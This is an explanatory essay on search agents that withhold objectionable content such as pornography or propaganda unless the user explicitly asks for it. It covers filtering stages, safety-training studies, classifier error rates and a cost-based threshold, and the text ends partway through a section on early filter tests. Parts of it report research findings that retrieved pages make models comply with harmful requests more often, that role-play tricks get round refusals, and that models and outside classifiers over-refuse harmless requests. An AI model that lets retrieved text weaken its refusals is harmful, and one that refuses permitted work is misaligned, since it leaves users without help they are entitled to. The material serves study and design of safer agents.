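# Search agents that leave out objectionable content unless the user asks for it

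## The rule: leave it out unless asked

A search agent, called a web bot in older writing, is software that searches on a person's behalf without step-by-step direction. Its builder has to decide how it should handle material that many people find objectionable. The agent can return everything, withhold some things from everyone, or follow a middle policy called default exclusion, which leaves the material out unless the user explicitly asks for it.

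The philosopher Michael Nagenborg (2007) described that middle policy in *Artificial moral agents*. He wrote that certain content, such as pornography or propaganda, might be thought to conflict with moral norms. A web bot that respects those norms while searching the internet will keep such content out of its results "unless explicitly being told to do so". He did not define pornography or propaganda, or explain what counts as telling the bot or who may do it. But he offered the policy only to illustrate a definition, in a short paper about how such software might affect relations between rich and poor countries.

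### What Nagenborg meant by an agent

The definition starts from the difference between an agent and an ordinary program. Designers make a program as a tool for people to use and an agent as a partner to interact with. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, had proposed a formal definition to tell the two apart, but Nagenborg thinks that their title question mostly comes up when someone inspects a finished product, and that the labels are more useful while the software is still being designed. Delegation distinguishes an agent from a program. A person hands the agent a task that they could probably do themselves if they had the time, and the agent responds to its surroundings and can begin work without anyone starting it.

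Nagenborg warns against applying Kant's sense of "autonomy" to software. In Kant's ethics, autonomy belongs to persons, who give themselves the moral law. Nagenborg calls an agent autonomous if it can complete a task someone delegates to it and return the results without direct human interference. He also contrasts a free chooser, who does whatever they like, with an autonomous person, who chooses for reasons. Software need not have reasons, but its user expects something better than random output. For instance, an agent that searches for scientific literature should not return documents that plainly fall short of scientific standards.

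On this account, an artificial moral agent is an artificial agent "guided by norms, which we as human beings consider to have a moral content". It does not need to be conscious. By this definition, the literature agent and the web bot that leaves out pornography differ only in the kind of norm they apply.

Nagenborg then distinguishes agents with fixed norms, which follow rules they cannot change, from agents that form their own norms. His examples of the first kind are the fictional RoboCop and, if search engines count as agents, the German versions of the large search engines. German law keeps some documents from people under 18 and bans the distribution of others. The major search engines had signed a voluntary agreement not to link German users to documents banned in other media. Nagenborg's description of the agreement mentions no exception for users who ask for such documents, so these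 search engines, unlike his imagined web bot, apparently do not give way to a request.

An agent that forms its own norms derives them from its users' preferences, so it might learn one set from a European user and another from an African user. Nagenborg offers this as a possible reply to the worry about "digital imperialism", the export of rich countries' morals in their software. He also notes that bad users could train such an agent to behave badly.

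Philosophers disagree about whether software can be a moral agent in any fuller sense. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that it can be one without free will, mental states or responsibility, so long as it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state and can change the rules by which it does so. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, reply that an agent running on a table of rules it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They argue that the designer keeps strong responsibility even when the agent can rewrite the whole table. The filtering question does not depend on this dispute, because under either theory the user doesn't see a page left out of the results, and somebody still has to decide whether it should be included.

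### How a search works

When someone types a question, a search engine consults a store of pages it gathered earlier rather than reading the web at that moment. Google's *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works*, updated in August 2025, divides the work into three stages.

There is no central register of web pages, so programs called crawlers find new pages mostly by following links from known pages, then download their text, images and video. Some pages are off limits because the site's owner disallows crawling or requires visitors to log in. In the next step, indexing, software analyses each downloaded page, including its title and image descriptions, groups near-duplicates, and picks one page to represent each group. It may then store what it has collected in a very large database called the index.

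The last stage, serving, begins when a user enters a query, usually a few words. The engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by what Google describes as hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops therefore gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong. The result page is essentially a ranked list of links. Google doesn't guarantee that a page will make it through all three stages.

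Rankings can also depend on what the company knows about the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* gives the example of someone who types "eagles" and may get birds, an American football team or a rock band, depending on the company's profile of them. This makes a filter hard to notice, because comparing results with a friend proves little when the two lists would have differed anyway. The results also don't show why a page is missing. Crawlers may not have found it, its owner may have blocked them, it may have ranked three hundredth, or somebody may have classed it as objectionable.

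### When a language model does the searching

In a language-model search agent, a language model writes the queries, reads the pages and composes the answer. The user types a request in ordinary prose and may never see a list of links. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) records how two open-source agents of this kind work. The model reasons about the question, issues a query, receives the top three documents, reasons again, then searches again or answers. The amount of searching depends heavily on the model. On one set of 7,405 questions, with the same retrieval method, a smaller version of one agent issued 284 queries in total and a larger version issued about 21,700.

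Commercial systems also vary in how often they search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on the same 1,000 user prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of such a gap comes from hidden instructions that the company supplies along with the user's message. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat under the same instructions.

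For a rule that depends on what the user asks for, how a model rewrites prompts into search queries matters more than how often it searches. Nearly 80 per cent of the donated prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries that the models wrote had fewer than 10 to 15. Amani and colleagues traced about 30 per cent of the terms in the opening queries to the user's latest message and about 80 per cent to the earlier conversation (the two overlap). A user's explicit request may therefore be several messages back, in words that the model leaves out of its query. A model may also add a term that the user never wrote.

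Leaving a page out of a list of search results means leaving out its link, but an agent can omit the link and still repeat the page's claims in its answer. In the donated conversations, the searches behind ChatGPT's answers returned about 43 pages per prompt, and the answers cited about four. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of the claims in the answers were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. The models did not necessarily take those claims from the pages, because they could have learned the same facts in training. Still, counting links cannot establish whether an agent has kept a propaganda site's claims out of its answer.

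The absence of a source isn't evidence of a moral filter either. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but did not appear in Claude's. They attribute this to the different preferences of the search engines behind the agents. A user who noticed that videos were missing could not have learned the reason from the answer.

### The rule as a condition

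Nagenborg's sentence becomes easier to examine when one writes it out for a single page and a single user:

The agent withholds a page from a user if the page belongs to an excluded class, the user has not explicitly requested that class, and no stronger rule applies.

The class and the request come from his web bot. The clause about stronger rules does not, but his German example shows why the condition needs one, because a legal ban keeps a document out even if the user asks for it. A stronger rule can also override the default by letting content in. An operator, meaning a business, school or other body that deploys a company's agent for its own users, might run a picture archive and switch the exclusion off for its whole staff.

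The request has to cover *that class* of content, so a user who asks for propaganda has not also asked for pornography. The condition only determines when to withhold a page, and a requested page may still rank too low for anyone to see it.

*Webbot* (Floridi and Sanders, 1999) gives a worked example of a program that filters unwanted email. The program is faulty if it stops a message that should reach the user or lets through one that should not, and the number of these mistakes measures how badly it has done. For a search agent, the first mistake is called over-blocking, which is withholding material outside the excluded class. The second is under-blocking, which is showing material in that class that the agent should have withheld. Simply counting mistakes gives both kinds the same weight, which few people would accept without knowing what the material was.

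The predicate in the email example has one argument, the message. Default exclusion needs two, *pass(c, u)*, because it can be right to withhold a page from one user and wrong to withhold the same page from another. The agent can therefore make a further mistake, leaving out a page that belongs to the class when the user asked for it. Testing the filter on labelled pages can't detect this mistake without a record of what each user asked for.

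A user might ask a language-model search agent to gather material on the history of wartime posters and nude photography, perhaps for a lecture or an exhibition. This is ordinary picture research, but it involves both of the classes that Nagenborg named.

A recruitment poster is propaganda on most understandings of the word. A museum page that shows the poster beside a curator's commentary contains propaganda, but it is much less clear that the page itself is propaganda. With nude photography, the picture itself can be hard to classify, since a photograph that a studio once sold secretly may now hang in a gallery. An agent that sorts whole pages will treat such cases differently from one that sorts single images.

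It is also unclear what the user asked for, because the request contains neither "propaganda" nor "pornography". On a strict reading, both exclusions still apply, and the user receives a history of wartime posters that leaves out the posters. On a looser reading, anyone who asks for wartime posters is also asking for propaganda, which seems right. This reasoning doesn't extend to the photographs, because plenty of nude photography is not pornography and a person may well want one without the other.

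The agent may have only the words of a request to go on, and a fifty-year-old picture editor would use the same words as a fourteen-year-old doing homework. Nagenborg's phrase "being told" also doesn't specify who tells the agent. It could be the user, but a parent or a school might claim the right to speak for the user.

Finally, the list of excluded classes may come from the provider (the company that runs the search engine or supplies the model), an operator, or a legislature, and their lists may differ. For example, one country may keep a wartime poster in its national museum while another forbids its display. In either country, the agent works from a list that the user has very likely never seen.

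## Where in a search material can be withheld

A builder who adopts default exclusion must also choose where in the search to apply it. A language-model search agent can withhold material at six steps, each of which takes an input and produces a smaller or different output.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Pages that crawlers have downloaded | The pages that any search can find |
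| Query | The user's words | A search query, an altered query or a refusal to search |
| Ranking | Every page that matches the query | The same pages in order |
| Display | The ranked results | Results with some items missing or blurred |
| Reading | Results and pages the agent could open | The text the language model works from |
| Answer | That text, plus what the model learned in training | A written answer or a refusal |

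An ordinary search engine stops after the display stage. The stage at which material is withheld matters to users because a missing page leaves a visible gap at only some stages, and asking for the page helps at only some.

### The index

Removing a page from the index is the strictest way to withhold it, because the page then cannot appear in any result. Search companies do this, or something with the same effect, to illegal material. According to Brave's *Safe Search* help page, its search engine does not return content flagged as unlawful, while its filter for adult content is optional. Google's guide for site owners, *SafeSearch and your website*, warns that Google may limit or prevent the discovery of an explicit page if it cannot fetch the page's video and its automated systems indicate possible child sexual abuse material.

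If a page is removed before the search runs, the user cannot get it back by asking for it. Neither the user nor the agent can see that it is missing, because the next result moves up and the search tool still returns the best matches among the remaining pages, however poor they are.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested search agents on 557 factual questions using an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the index intact and once after deleting every passage that held the answer. After the deletion, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded with a form of "I don't know" to 16 per cent of the questions in one set and 41 per cent in the other. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, did so for 2 per cent or fewer. Of the answers that the agents made up, 65 per cent contained words copied from an irrelevant passage that the search tool had returned.

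The researchers then had the tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Haiku now declined 34 per cent of the questions in one set and 80 per cent in the other, but Opus still declined fewer than 5 per cent. It answered from memory instead, and was right on more than 40 per cent of the questions without any supporting passage. Removing a page from an index evidently does not remove what a model learned in training from that page or others like it. The questions were harmless trivia, but an agent whose index lacked propaganda would face the same situation.

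Some tools show the model when a search has failed. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, a search that matches nothing gives the model an empty list. The model can't tell from an empty list whether the page never existed or somebody removed it.

The user in the earlier example wants material on the history of wartime posters and nude photography. If the search engine has removed one country's posters because the law forbids their display, the agent will probably write a fluent history of wartime posters from the pages that remain. Adding "including propaganda" to the request would not restore the removed posters.

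### The query

A language-model agent writes its own query, so it can withhold material before the search begins by declining to search or by choosing terms that will not return it.

An altered query is harder for a user to spot than a refusal, which is immediately obvious. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the record of each search usually includes the query, so a business that builds on the tool can generally check it. The business's users can check only if the product shows them the query.

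The picture researcher's agent might rewrite the query "nude photography" as "history of art photography". It would then find few nudes, even though no filter had withheld any. Asking again in plainer words may fix this if the user has guessed what went wrong.

Most tests of refusal use dangerous requests, but *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) includes a test of lawful shopping requests with politically marked wording, ten for each of eight agents. Four agents refused none of them outright, one refused a single request, and three refused two. Ten requests per agent give only rough rates, but some agents did stop lawful searches before the shop's catalogue could return anything.

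### Training an agent on its queries

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Illinois and Amazon tried to control what an agent searches for by training it. Their method is unrelated to Google's filter of the same name. They first measured how much harm a search tool adds. They gave harmful requests to four open models, with and without the ability to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and had another language model judge the answers. They report that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions.

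The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, as percentages. RRB (the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark), StrongREJECT and WildTeaming are sets of harmful requests, so lower is better. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Bamboogle are sets of ordinary questions, and the table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| Qwen-2.5-7B | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
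|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 39.2 | 19.7 | 32.8 |
| Search agent, no extra training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 |
| Trained for correct answers only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 | 38.3 | 38.7 |
| The same, with unsafe queries blocked | 30.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 54.6 | 38.3 | 40.8 |
| The same, with unsafe documents removed | 31.7 | 35.2 | 85.7 | 55.1 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
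| SafeSearch training | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 54.9 | 39.8 | 40.8 |

The effect of search varies a lot between models. With search, a Mistral model's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 1.9 to 11.2 per cent, while Qwen-2.5-14B's fell from 8.8 to 7.9 per cent. Models did badly with or without search on WildTeaming's requests, which use role play and other tricks to get round refusals.

The retrieved text seems to be part of the cause. The 7B model's rate on StrongREJECT rose to 51.0 per cent when the researchers attached search results to every request instead of letting the model decide whether to search.

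The SafeSearch method scores what the agent finally writes and also what it searches for along the way. For a harmful request, and assuming that the answer has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.5 × [F + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

F is the score for the final answer. It is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe, and otherwise ranges from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full and helpful reply. Each v is the score for one query, for up to three queries. It is +1 if the query is safe, −3.5 if it is unsafe, and 0 if the agent made no such query. The researchers mixed these harmful requests with ordinary questions, for which the agent earned its reward by answering correctly.

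An agent that refuses without searching therefore scores 0.5, and one that searches safely and then gives a safe, fully helpful answer scores about 2. An unsafe first query lowers the total by less than 0.02, but the method applies the query scores at the query itself instead of at the end of the answer, so the model gets a signal about that step. Without the query scores, the harmful rate on StrongREJECT was 5.8 per cent instead of 0.2.

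The near-zero figures in the last row should be read with some caution, because the model that judged those answers also assigned the rewards during training. The researchers scored the answers again with Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human labels 94 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the original judge. By its scoring, the SafeSearch agent gave harmful answers to between 6 and 16 per cent of requests, depending on the set, and the agent trained only for correctness did so for between 35 and 92 per cent. This is still a large reduction, roughly 80 to 85 per cent, but less than the "over 90%" in the paper's summary.

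Much of the change was in how often the agent searched. The agent trained for correctness used its search tool on 63 to 73 per cent of the harmful requests, and the SafeSearch agent on 5 to 22 per cent. A user would see only the answer, not whether the agent had searched. The user also could not undo the training by asking, because the method steers the agent away from requests for harmful material, however explicit they are.

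### Ranking and display

A low rank is more likely to hide a page from an agent than from a person. A person can scroll to the fourth page of results, but an agent that receives only the top three or five documents will never read the sixth. The user can't tell whether a page is missing because it was demoted or because it was irrelevant.

People outside a search company can sometimes adjust how its results are ranked. Glama, a directory of tools for agents, lists a parameter in Brave's search tool that re-ranks results by custom rules, which Brave calls Goggles. An operator could use these rules to rank pornography too low for an agent to see, without removing it. A precise request can partly undo a demotion, because it changes which pages match best. For example, a search for a poster's title will probably find it even if a search for "wartime art" would not.

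Google SafeSearch works on the results of this process and has three settings. Filter blocks all explicit results and is the default when Google's systems indicate that the user may be under 18. Blur, the default for everyone else, blurs explicit images but can still show explicit text and links if they are relevant to the search. Off shows all results.

People who manage their own Google accounts can change the setting. Parents control it for accounts they manage, schools can control it for their pupils, and the administrator of a device or network can lock it to Filter. Users therefore ask Google for explicit content mainly by changing the setting, which some people searching at home or school cannot do. Blur is a partial exception, because it can show explicit links when a query is explicit enough to make them relevant.

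According to Google's guide for site owners, Google SafeSearch is meant to filter visual depictions of sexual content, nudity, sex toys, escort services, and violence or gore, as well as links to pages that contain explicit content. The list does not include propaganda, so of the two classes Nagenborg named, SafeSearch excludes only pornography.

With Blur on, the picture researcher sees the posters and blurred versions of the nude photographs, and so knows there are pictures to ask for. Filter removes the photographs without showing that anything is missing, and it may remove posters too. Google advises site owners with many explicit pages to keep them in a separate directory or domain, because its systems might otherwise classify the whole site as explicit and filter all of it. A museum that mixes its nudes with its other holdings could therefore lose its poster collection from the results.

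A poster that shows mutilated bodies might also count as gore, regardless of its political message. The museum's educational purpose would not exempt it, since Google treats nudity as explicit even on a page that uses it to illustrate a medical procedure. Google also excludes explicit pages from some features of the results page, such as featured snippets (extracts that Google displays prominently) and video previews.

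Google tells site owners to check whether SafeSearch affects a page by running a search that normally finds it and then turning SafeSearch on. Users can make the same comparison unless someone has locked their setting. Some engines display a notice when they withhold results, but an answer in a Microsoft forum thread, *Safe search set to 'strict'*, suggests that programs using Bing's search interface did not receive its notice.

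Google SafeSearch affects only Google Search, so a user's setting does not carry over to an agent. A school can force SafeSearch on by redirecting Google's addresses on its own network, but an agent that searches from its provider's servers would bypass that redirect.

### The pages an agent may read

Developers who connect a language model to a search tool have their own controls, most of which filter by web address. OpenAI lets a developer list up to 100 domains to allow or up to 100 to block, and each entry covers the site's subdomains. Anthropic accepts a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in one request, and an entry can name a single section of a site. An organisation can also set a list for everyone who builds on its account. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, an individual request can narrow that list but not widen it.

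The developer's program sends these lists with the user's question, so the user does not write them and may not know they exist. Telling the agent "I do want the propaganda" does not change the lists.

Domain lists suit a developer who wants medical answers from five trusted health sites, but they work poorly for enforcing a moral norm. To keep propaganda out, a developer would have to list every site that carries it, and blocking a national museum for its wartime posters would also block the curators' essays about them. Blocking only part of the museum's site would do less damage, if the posters were in a separate section from the essays.

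A blocklist may also fail to exclude every domain on it. In a forum thread titled *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer using OpenAI's web search tool reported that blocked domains appeared among the agent's sources in 13 of 213 tests. Another participant could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs.

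Brave can filter results by content. Its filter for adult material can be set to off, moderate or strict, and the default is moderate for web searches and strict for news searches. In Glama's listing of Brave's tool for agents, this setting is an argument of the search call, so the model can choose a value each time it searches. Of all these controls, this one comes closest to Nagenborg's rule, because the exclusion is on by default and an agent that recognises an explicit request can lift it for a single search. Brave has no equivalent setting for propaganda.

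A developer can see much of what an agent read. OpenAI provides a complete list of the URLs that the model consulted, whether or not it cited them, but the list does not include pages that a filter blocked. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can write code that discards irrelevant results before they reach the model. If the developer chooses to leave the raw results out of the response, the developer cannot see what the code discarded either.

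### Judging the page and the request

An agent could also read each page as it arrives and skip the objectionable ones. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that this would work well.

Researchers collected 1,405 real web pages about 320 harmful behaviours and graded each page's stance, from arguing against the behaviour to helping with it. Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then had to fetch a page and respond to a harmful request based on it. GPT-4o scored each response from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance.

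The models averaged 1.80 without any page and 2.91 with pages that helped. Pages that warned against the behaviour also raised the average, to 2.25, which is 25 per cent higher than with no page. The increase appeared in seven of the eight models. Pages on unrelated topics had no such effect, so a page's topic seems to matter more than its message. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page about a harmful subject activates the model's existing knowledge of it, and they found that the harmful details in the responses were often absent from the page.

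In tests on six of the models, replacing each page with a 400-word summary removed about a third of the increase that retrieval had caused.

Commercial models showed the same tendency, but it was much weaker. Pages that warned against the behaviour raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, and those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. These are older models, and they refused most of the requests.

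The study did not test whether propaganda works in the same way. If it does, skipping the posters would not be enough, because a curator's essay that condemns a poster could lead the model to reproduce the poster's claims from memory.

A filter also has trouble recognising risky pages. Nawal and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe text, flagged only 39 per cent of the pages that directly helped with a harmful behaviour. They then tested it on 577 pairs of a harmful request and a page about the same behaviour. It flagged 97.1 per cent of the pairs when given only the request, 45.6 per cent when given only the page, and 86.1 per cent when given both. It flagged none of 488 harmless pairs. When the researchers kept the pages but replaced each harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the page, the rate for request and page together fell to 35.0 per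 cent.

The filter was mostly reacting to what the user wanted. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, where an explicit request is a good reason to stop. But for content that is left out by default, such a request is the reason to include it. A filter of this kind could withhold the nude photographs because the picture researcher had asked for them, and show them to someone who had only asked for a summary of the museum's page.

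Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Nawal and colleagues tested default exclusion. Both studies used harmful instructions that a model should refuse from anyone, not searches for lawful pornography or propaganda, so their numbers can't be applied to lawful material. Some of the test requests involve misinformation, but they ask the model to write it, whereas the picture researcher wants to find what others have made.

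Zhan and colleagues' definition of harm would also need to change first. Their judge counted sexual content as unsafe regardless of whether it was lawful or the user had asked for it. Training with that judge would discourage an agent from returning lawful pornography even to an adult who had explicitly requested it.

### The written answer

At the last stage, the model has the text and can still leave parts out of its answer or decline to answer. Users can see a refusal, but they usually can't spot an omission unless they open the cited pages and compare. A history of wartime posters can describe the colours and printing methods without quoting a slogan, and a reader who doesn't know the posters would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. A follow-up request for the slogans may well recover them, since the model already has the text.

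Retrieved pages can make a model refuse more or less often, so its refusals become less predictable. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval generally lowered refusal rates on biased and harmful requests, in some cases to about those of "uncensored" models, whose built-in refusals have been deliberately disabled. This agrees with the two studies of harmful instructions.

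Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that retrieved text can also cause over-refusal, in which a model declines a request that its own rules allow. They paired harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which could be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 per cent of the questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 per cent. The Llama model refused more often when more of the passages were harmful, and it was most likely to refuse questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

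Refusals of this kind may be fairly easy to reduce. Without retraining the models, Maskey and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity towards the pattern seen in safe answers, and the two rates dropped to 4.3 per cent and zero. But they chose the settings on part of the test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

Like Maskey's cases, the picture researcher's request is a harmless question whose answer is in pages full of objectionable text. One agent might refuse to write the history because the pages it fetched contain the posters' slogans, and another might repeat the slogans without comment. Llama and Qwen differ so much that the choice of model could matter more to this user than the wording of the request. However, both are small models, and the test passages were built from a collection of harmful replies rather than from the open web.

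Poor search results can also lead a model to refuse when it has no moral objection. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models given unhelpful pages may decline questions whose answers they know. A user told "I can't find anything on that" may not be able to tell whether the pages were useless or the model judged them objectionable.

Safety training also adds refusals, and the number depends on what the training rewards. Zhan and colleagues tested their agents on 300 prompts from OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The agent trained only for correct answers refused 1.0 per cent, and the SafeSearch agent refused 12.1 per cent. A version of it trained without the reward for helpfulness refused 27.3 per cent. Zhan and colleagues argue that some of these refusals were reasonable, because the prompts were ambiguous and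 the agent offered a safe alternative.

A separate program can check the answer after the model has written it. Nawal and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard. For agents with retrieved pages, it cut the share of harmful responses from 46.4 to 5.1 per cent, but its false-positive rate was 21 to 25 per cent, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for models without retrieved pages.

Commercial systems also use such checks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured refusals in six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without retrieval. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, a classifier outside the model blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4 per cent of the prompts, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 per cent, so the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the over-refusals. If a user explains that the photographs are for a museum lecture,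 the model may accept that, but the classifier may not take it into account. The user may never learn which of the two stopped the answer.

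## Recognising pornography, and what mistakes cost

An agent that leaves pornography out of a search needs some way to decide which pages are pornographic. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Oxford dictionary's definition, under which material is pornographic only if it is intended to stimulate erotic rather than aesthetic feelings. Software can't tell from a picture what the photographer intended, so most filters instead look for what is usually called explicit content, which their makers define by what is visible.

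Google SafeSearch judges pictures by what they show, so it counts even medical nudity as explicit. Google says it may also filter pages with pop-ups or advertisements that lead to explicit material. SafeSearch treats text less strictly. A Google content policy quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Has No Objective Metric For Adultness* (2021) permits medical and scientific terms for anatomy and sex education. John Mueller of Google offered that policy as a rough guide to what the filter might catch, but admitted that the company had no objective measure of "adultness". SafeSearch may therefore allow a written account of breast surgery even though it would filter a photograph of the surgery.

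### How a filter classifies a page

The easiest evidence to obtain is a label from the publisher. A site owner can add a line to a page's code that rates it "adult". Search Engine Land's *Google merges its SafeSearch help information into a single new document* lists a standard code called the RTA label as an alternative. Google describes the adult rating as one of its strongest signals. But labels only cover publishers who cooperate, and a pornographic site that wants visitors has little reason to label itself. Labels can also hide harmless pages. According to Google's *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit*, the filter removes every page with the adult rating regardless of its content, so a museum that labels too cautiously can hide its own collection.

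The next source of evidence is the page's words. A simple filter compares them with a list of sexual terms, so it misses a gallery of photographs captioned only with numbers and wrongly blocks innocent pages that share the vocabulary. An early version of Google SafeSearch, for example, left out a page titled "Hardcore Visual Basic Programming". Language models still have this problem to some extent. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that sensitive keywords caused the most over-blocking, even in plainly educational prompts such as anatomy homework, while some borderline sexual content got through because it avoided explicit terms.

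Google's systems also use the words in links. These can help to classify a page with little text, but a new page may have few links, and a page can be misclassified because of what it is associated with. Google warns site owners that explicit comments from users, or keywords that hackers have hidden in the code, may be enough to make a site count as explicit.

The first image filters measured how much of a picture was skin-coloured. Riccio and colleagues explain that the results depended on lighting and skin colour, and that the filters tended to misclassify people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies. Neural networks trained on labelled pictures later replaced them. A network gives each new picture a score, often between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the filter picks the score above which it hides the picture. Some classifiers use grades instead. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026)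 describes one that sorts images into neutral, low, medium and high. All of these use only the picture as input, so they can't take into account the caption, the artist's name or the fact that the page belongs to a museum.

The newest approach gives a written policy to a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models this way in *PolicyShiftGuard*, with policies that could make exceptions for art or medicine. A written exception is much easier to change than a trained network, but the policy's author has to have thought of the case, and the model has to follow the exception. Speed can also be a problem for an agent that has dozens of pictures to check. In these tests, Gemini 3 Flash took about six seconds per decision, while a small model trained for the task took about a sixth of a second.

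### Counting the mistakes

Three measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of pornographic pages that it hides. The false-positive rate is the share of non-pornographic pages that it hides, and precision is the share of hidden pages that are pornographic.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate checks 10,000 pages, of which 2 per cent are pornographic.

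| | Hidden | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic pages | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Innocent pages | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| All pages | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Of the 288 pages the filter hides, 190 are pornographic, so its precision is 66 per cent and about a third of what it hides is innocent. The filter catches 95 per cent of pornographic pages and wrongly hides only 1 per cent of innocent ones, but innocent pages outnumber pornographic ones by 49 to 1, so that 1 per cent amounts to 98 pages. If 20 per cent of the pages were pornographic, the same filter would hide 1,900 pornographic pages and 80 innocent ones, and its precision would be 96 per cent.

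A filter's maker can therefore truthfully report a low false-positive rate even when much of what the filter removes is harmless. Neither the false-positive rate nor the harmless share of removed content shows whether the filter is worth having, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Choosing when to hide a page

Let H be the harm done by hiding a page the user wanted, and S the harm done by showing pornography the user did not want. Let p be the probability that a page is pornographic, given all the evidence the filter has.

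Hiding the page is a mistake only if it is innocent, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of hiding it is (1 − p)H. Showing it is a mistake only if it is pornographic, so the expected cost of showing it is pS. The filter should hide the page when showing it would cost more:

pS > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + S) > H, and so

p > H / (H + S)

If unwanted pornography is four times as bad as a missing page, then S = 4, H = 1 and the threshold is 0.2. The agent should hide a page that has a 25 per cent chance of being pornographic, even though the page is probably innocent, because hiding it has an expected loss of 0.75, compared with 1 for showing it.

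With the same costs, showing all 10,000 pages would give a total of 800, since 200 of them are pornographic and count 4 each. The filter in the illustration reduces the total to 138, with 40 from the ten pornographic pages it misses and 98 from the 98 pages it wrongly hides, at 1 each. Someone who dislikes pornography this much should accept the filter even though a third of what it hides is innocent.

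Filters in use often have a much higher threshold. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports tests with a threshold of 0.7 for both *NudeNet*, an open-source nudity detector, and another image classifier. If their scores were true probabilities, that threshold would make sense only for someone who thought wrongly leaving out a page was more than twice as bad as showing unwanted pornography. But a score of 0.7 from a neural network doesn't necessarily mean that 70 per cent of pictures with that score are explicit, so a builder has to check the scores against labelled examples before using the formula.

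A user who explicitly asks for pornography loses nothing by seeing it, so S falls to zero and the threshold rises to H / H, which is 1. No probability is greater than 1, so the filter should hide nothing, however likely a page is to be pornographic. The case for showing everything is stronger than the formula suggests, because the user now wants the 190 pornographic pages that the filter had correctly hidden, which makes all 288 hidden pages mistakes.

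This works only if S counts only harm to the person searching. Harm to a child using an adult's account, or to someone filmed without consent, does not disappear when a user asks for pornography, so the rule needs its clause about stronger rules for such cases. S also does not fall for the picture researcher, who asked for nude photography rather than pornography.

H also varies between pages. Losing one of forty similar pages about bicycle repair does almost no harm, but losing the only clear page about contraception in a teenager's language could do a lot. A single threshold for the whole web doesn't account for this difference.

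### Two early tests

In 2002 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study by Caroline Richardson and colleagues of the filters that American schools and libraries used. They imitated a teenager's searches for health information and for pornography, sorted the resulting pages by content, and ran them through seven filtering products at different levels of strictness. The average block rates were:

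| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

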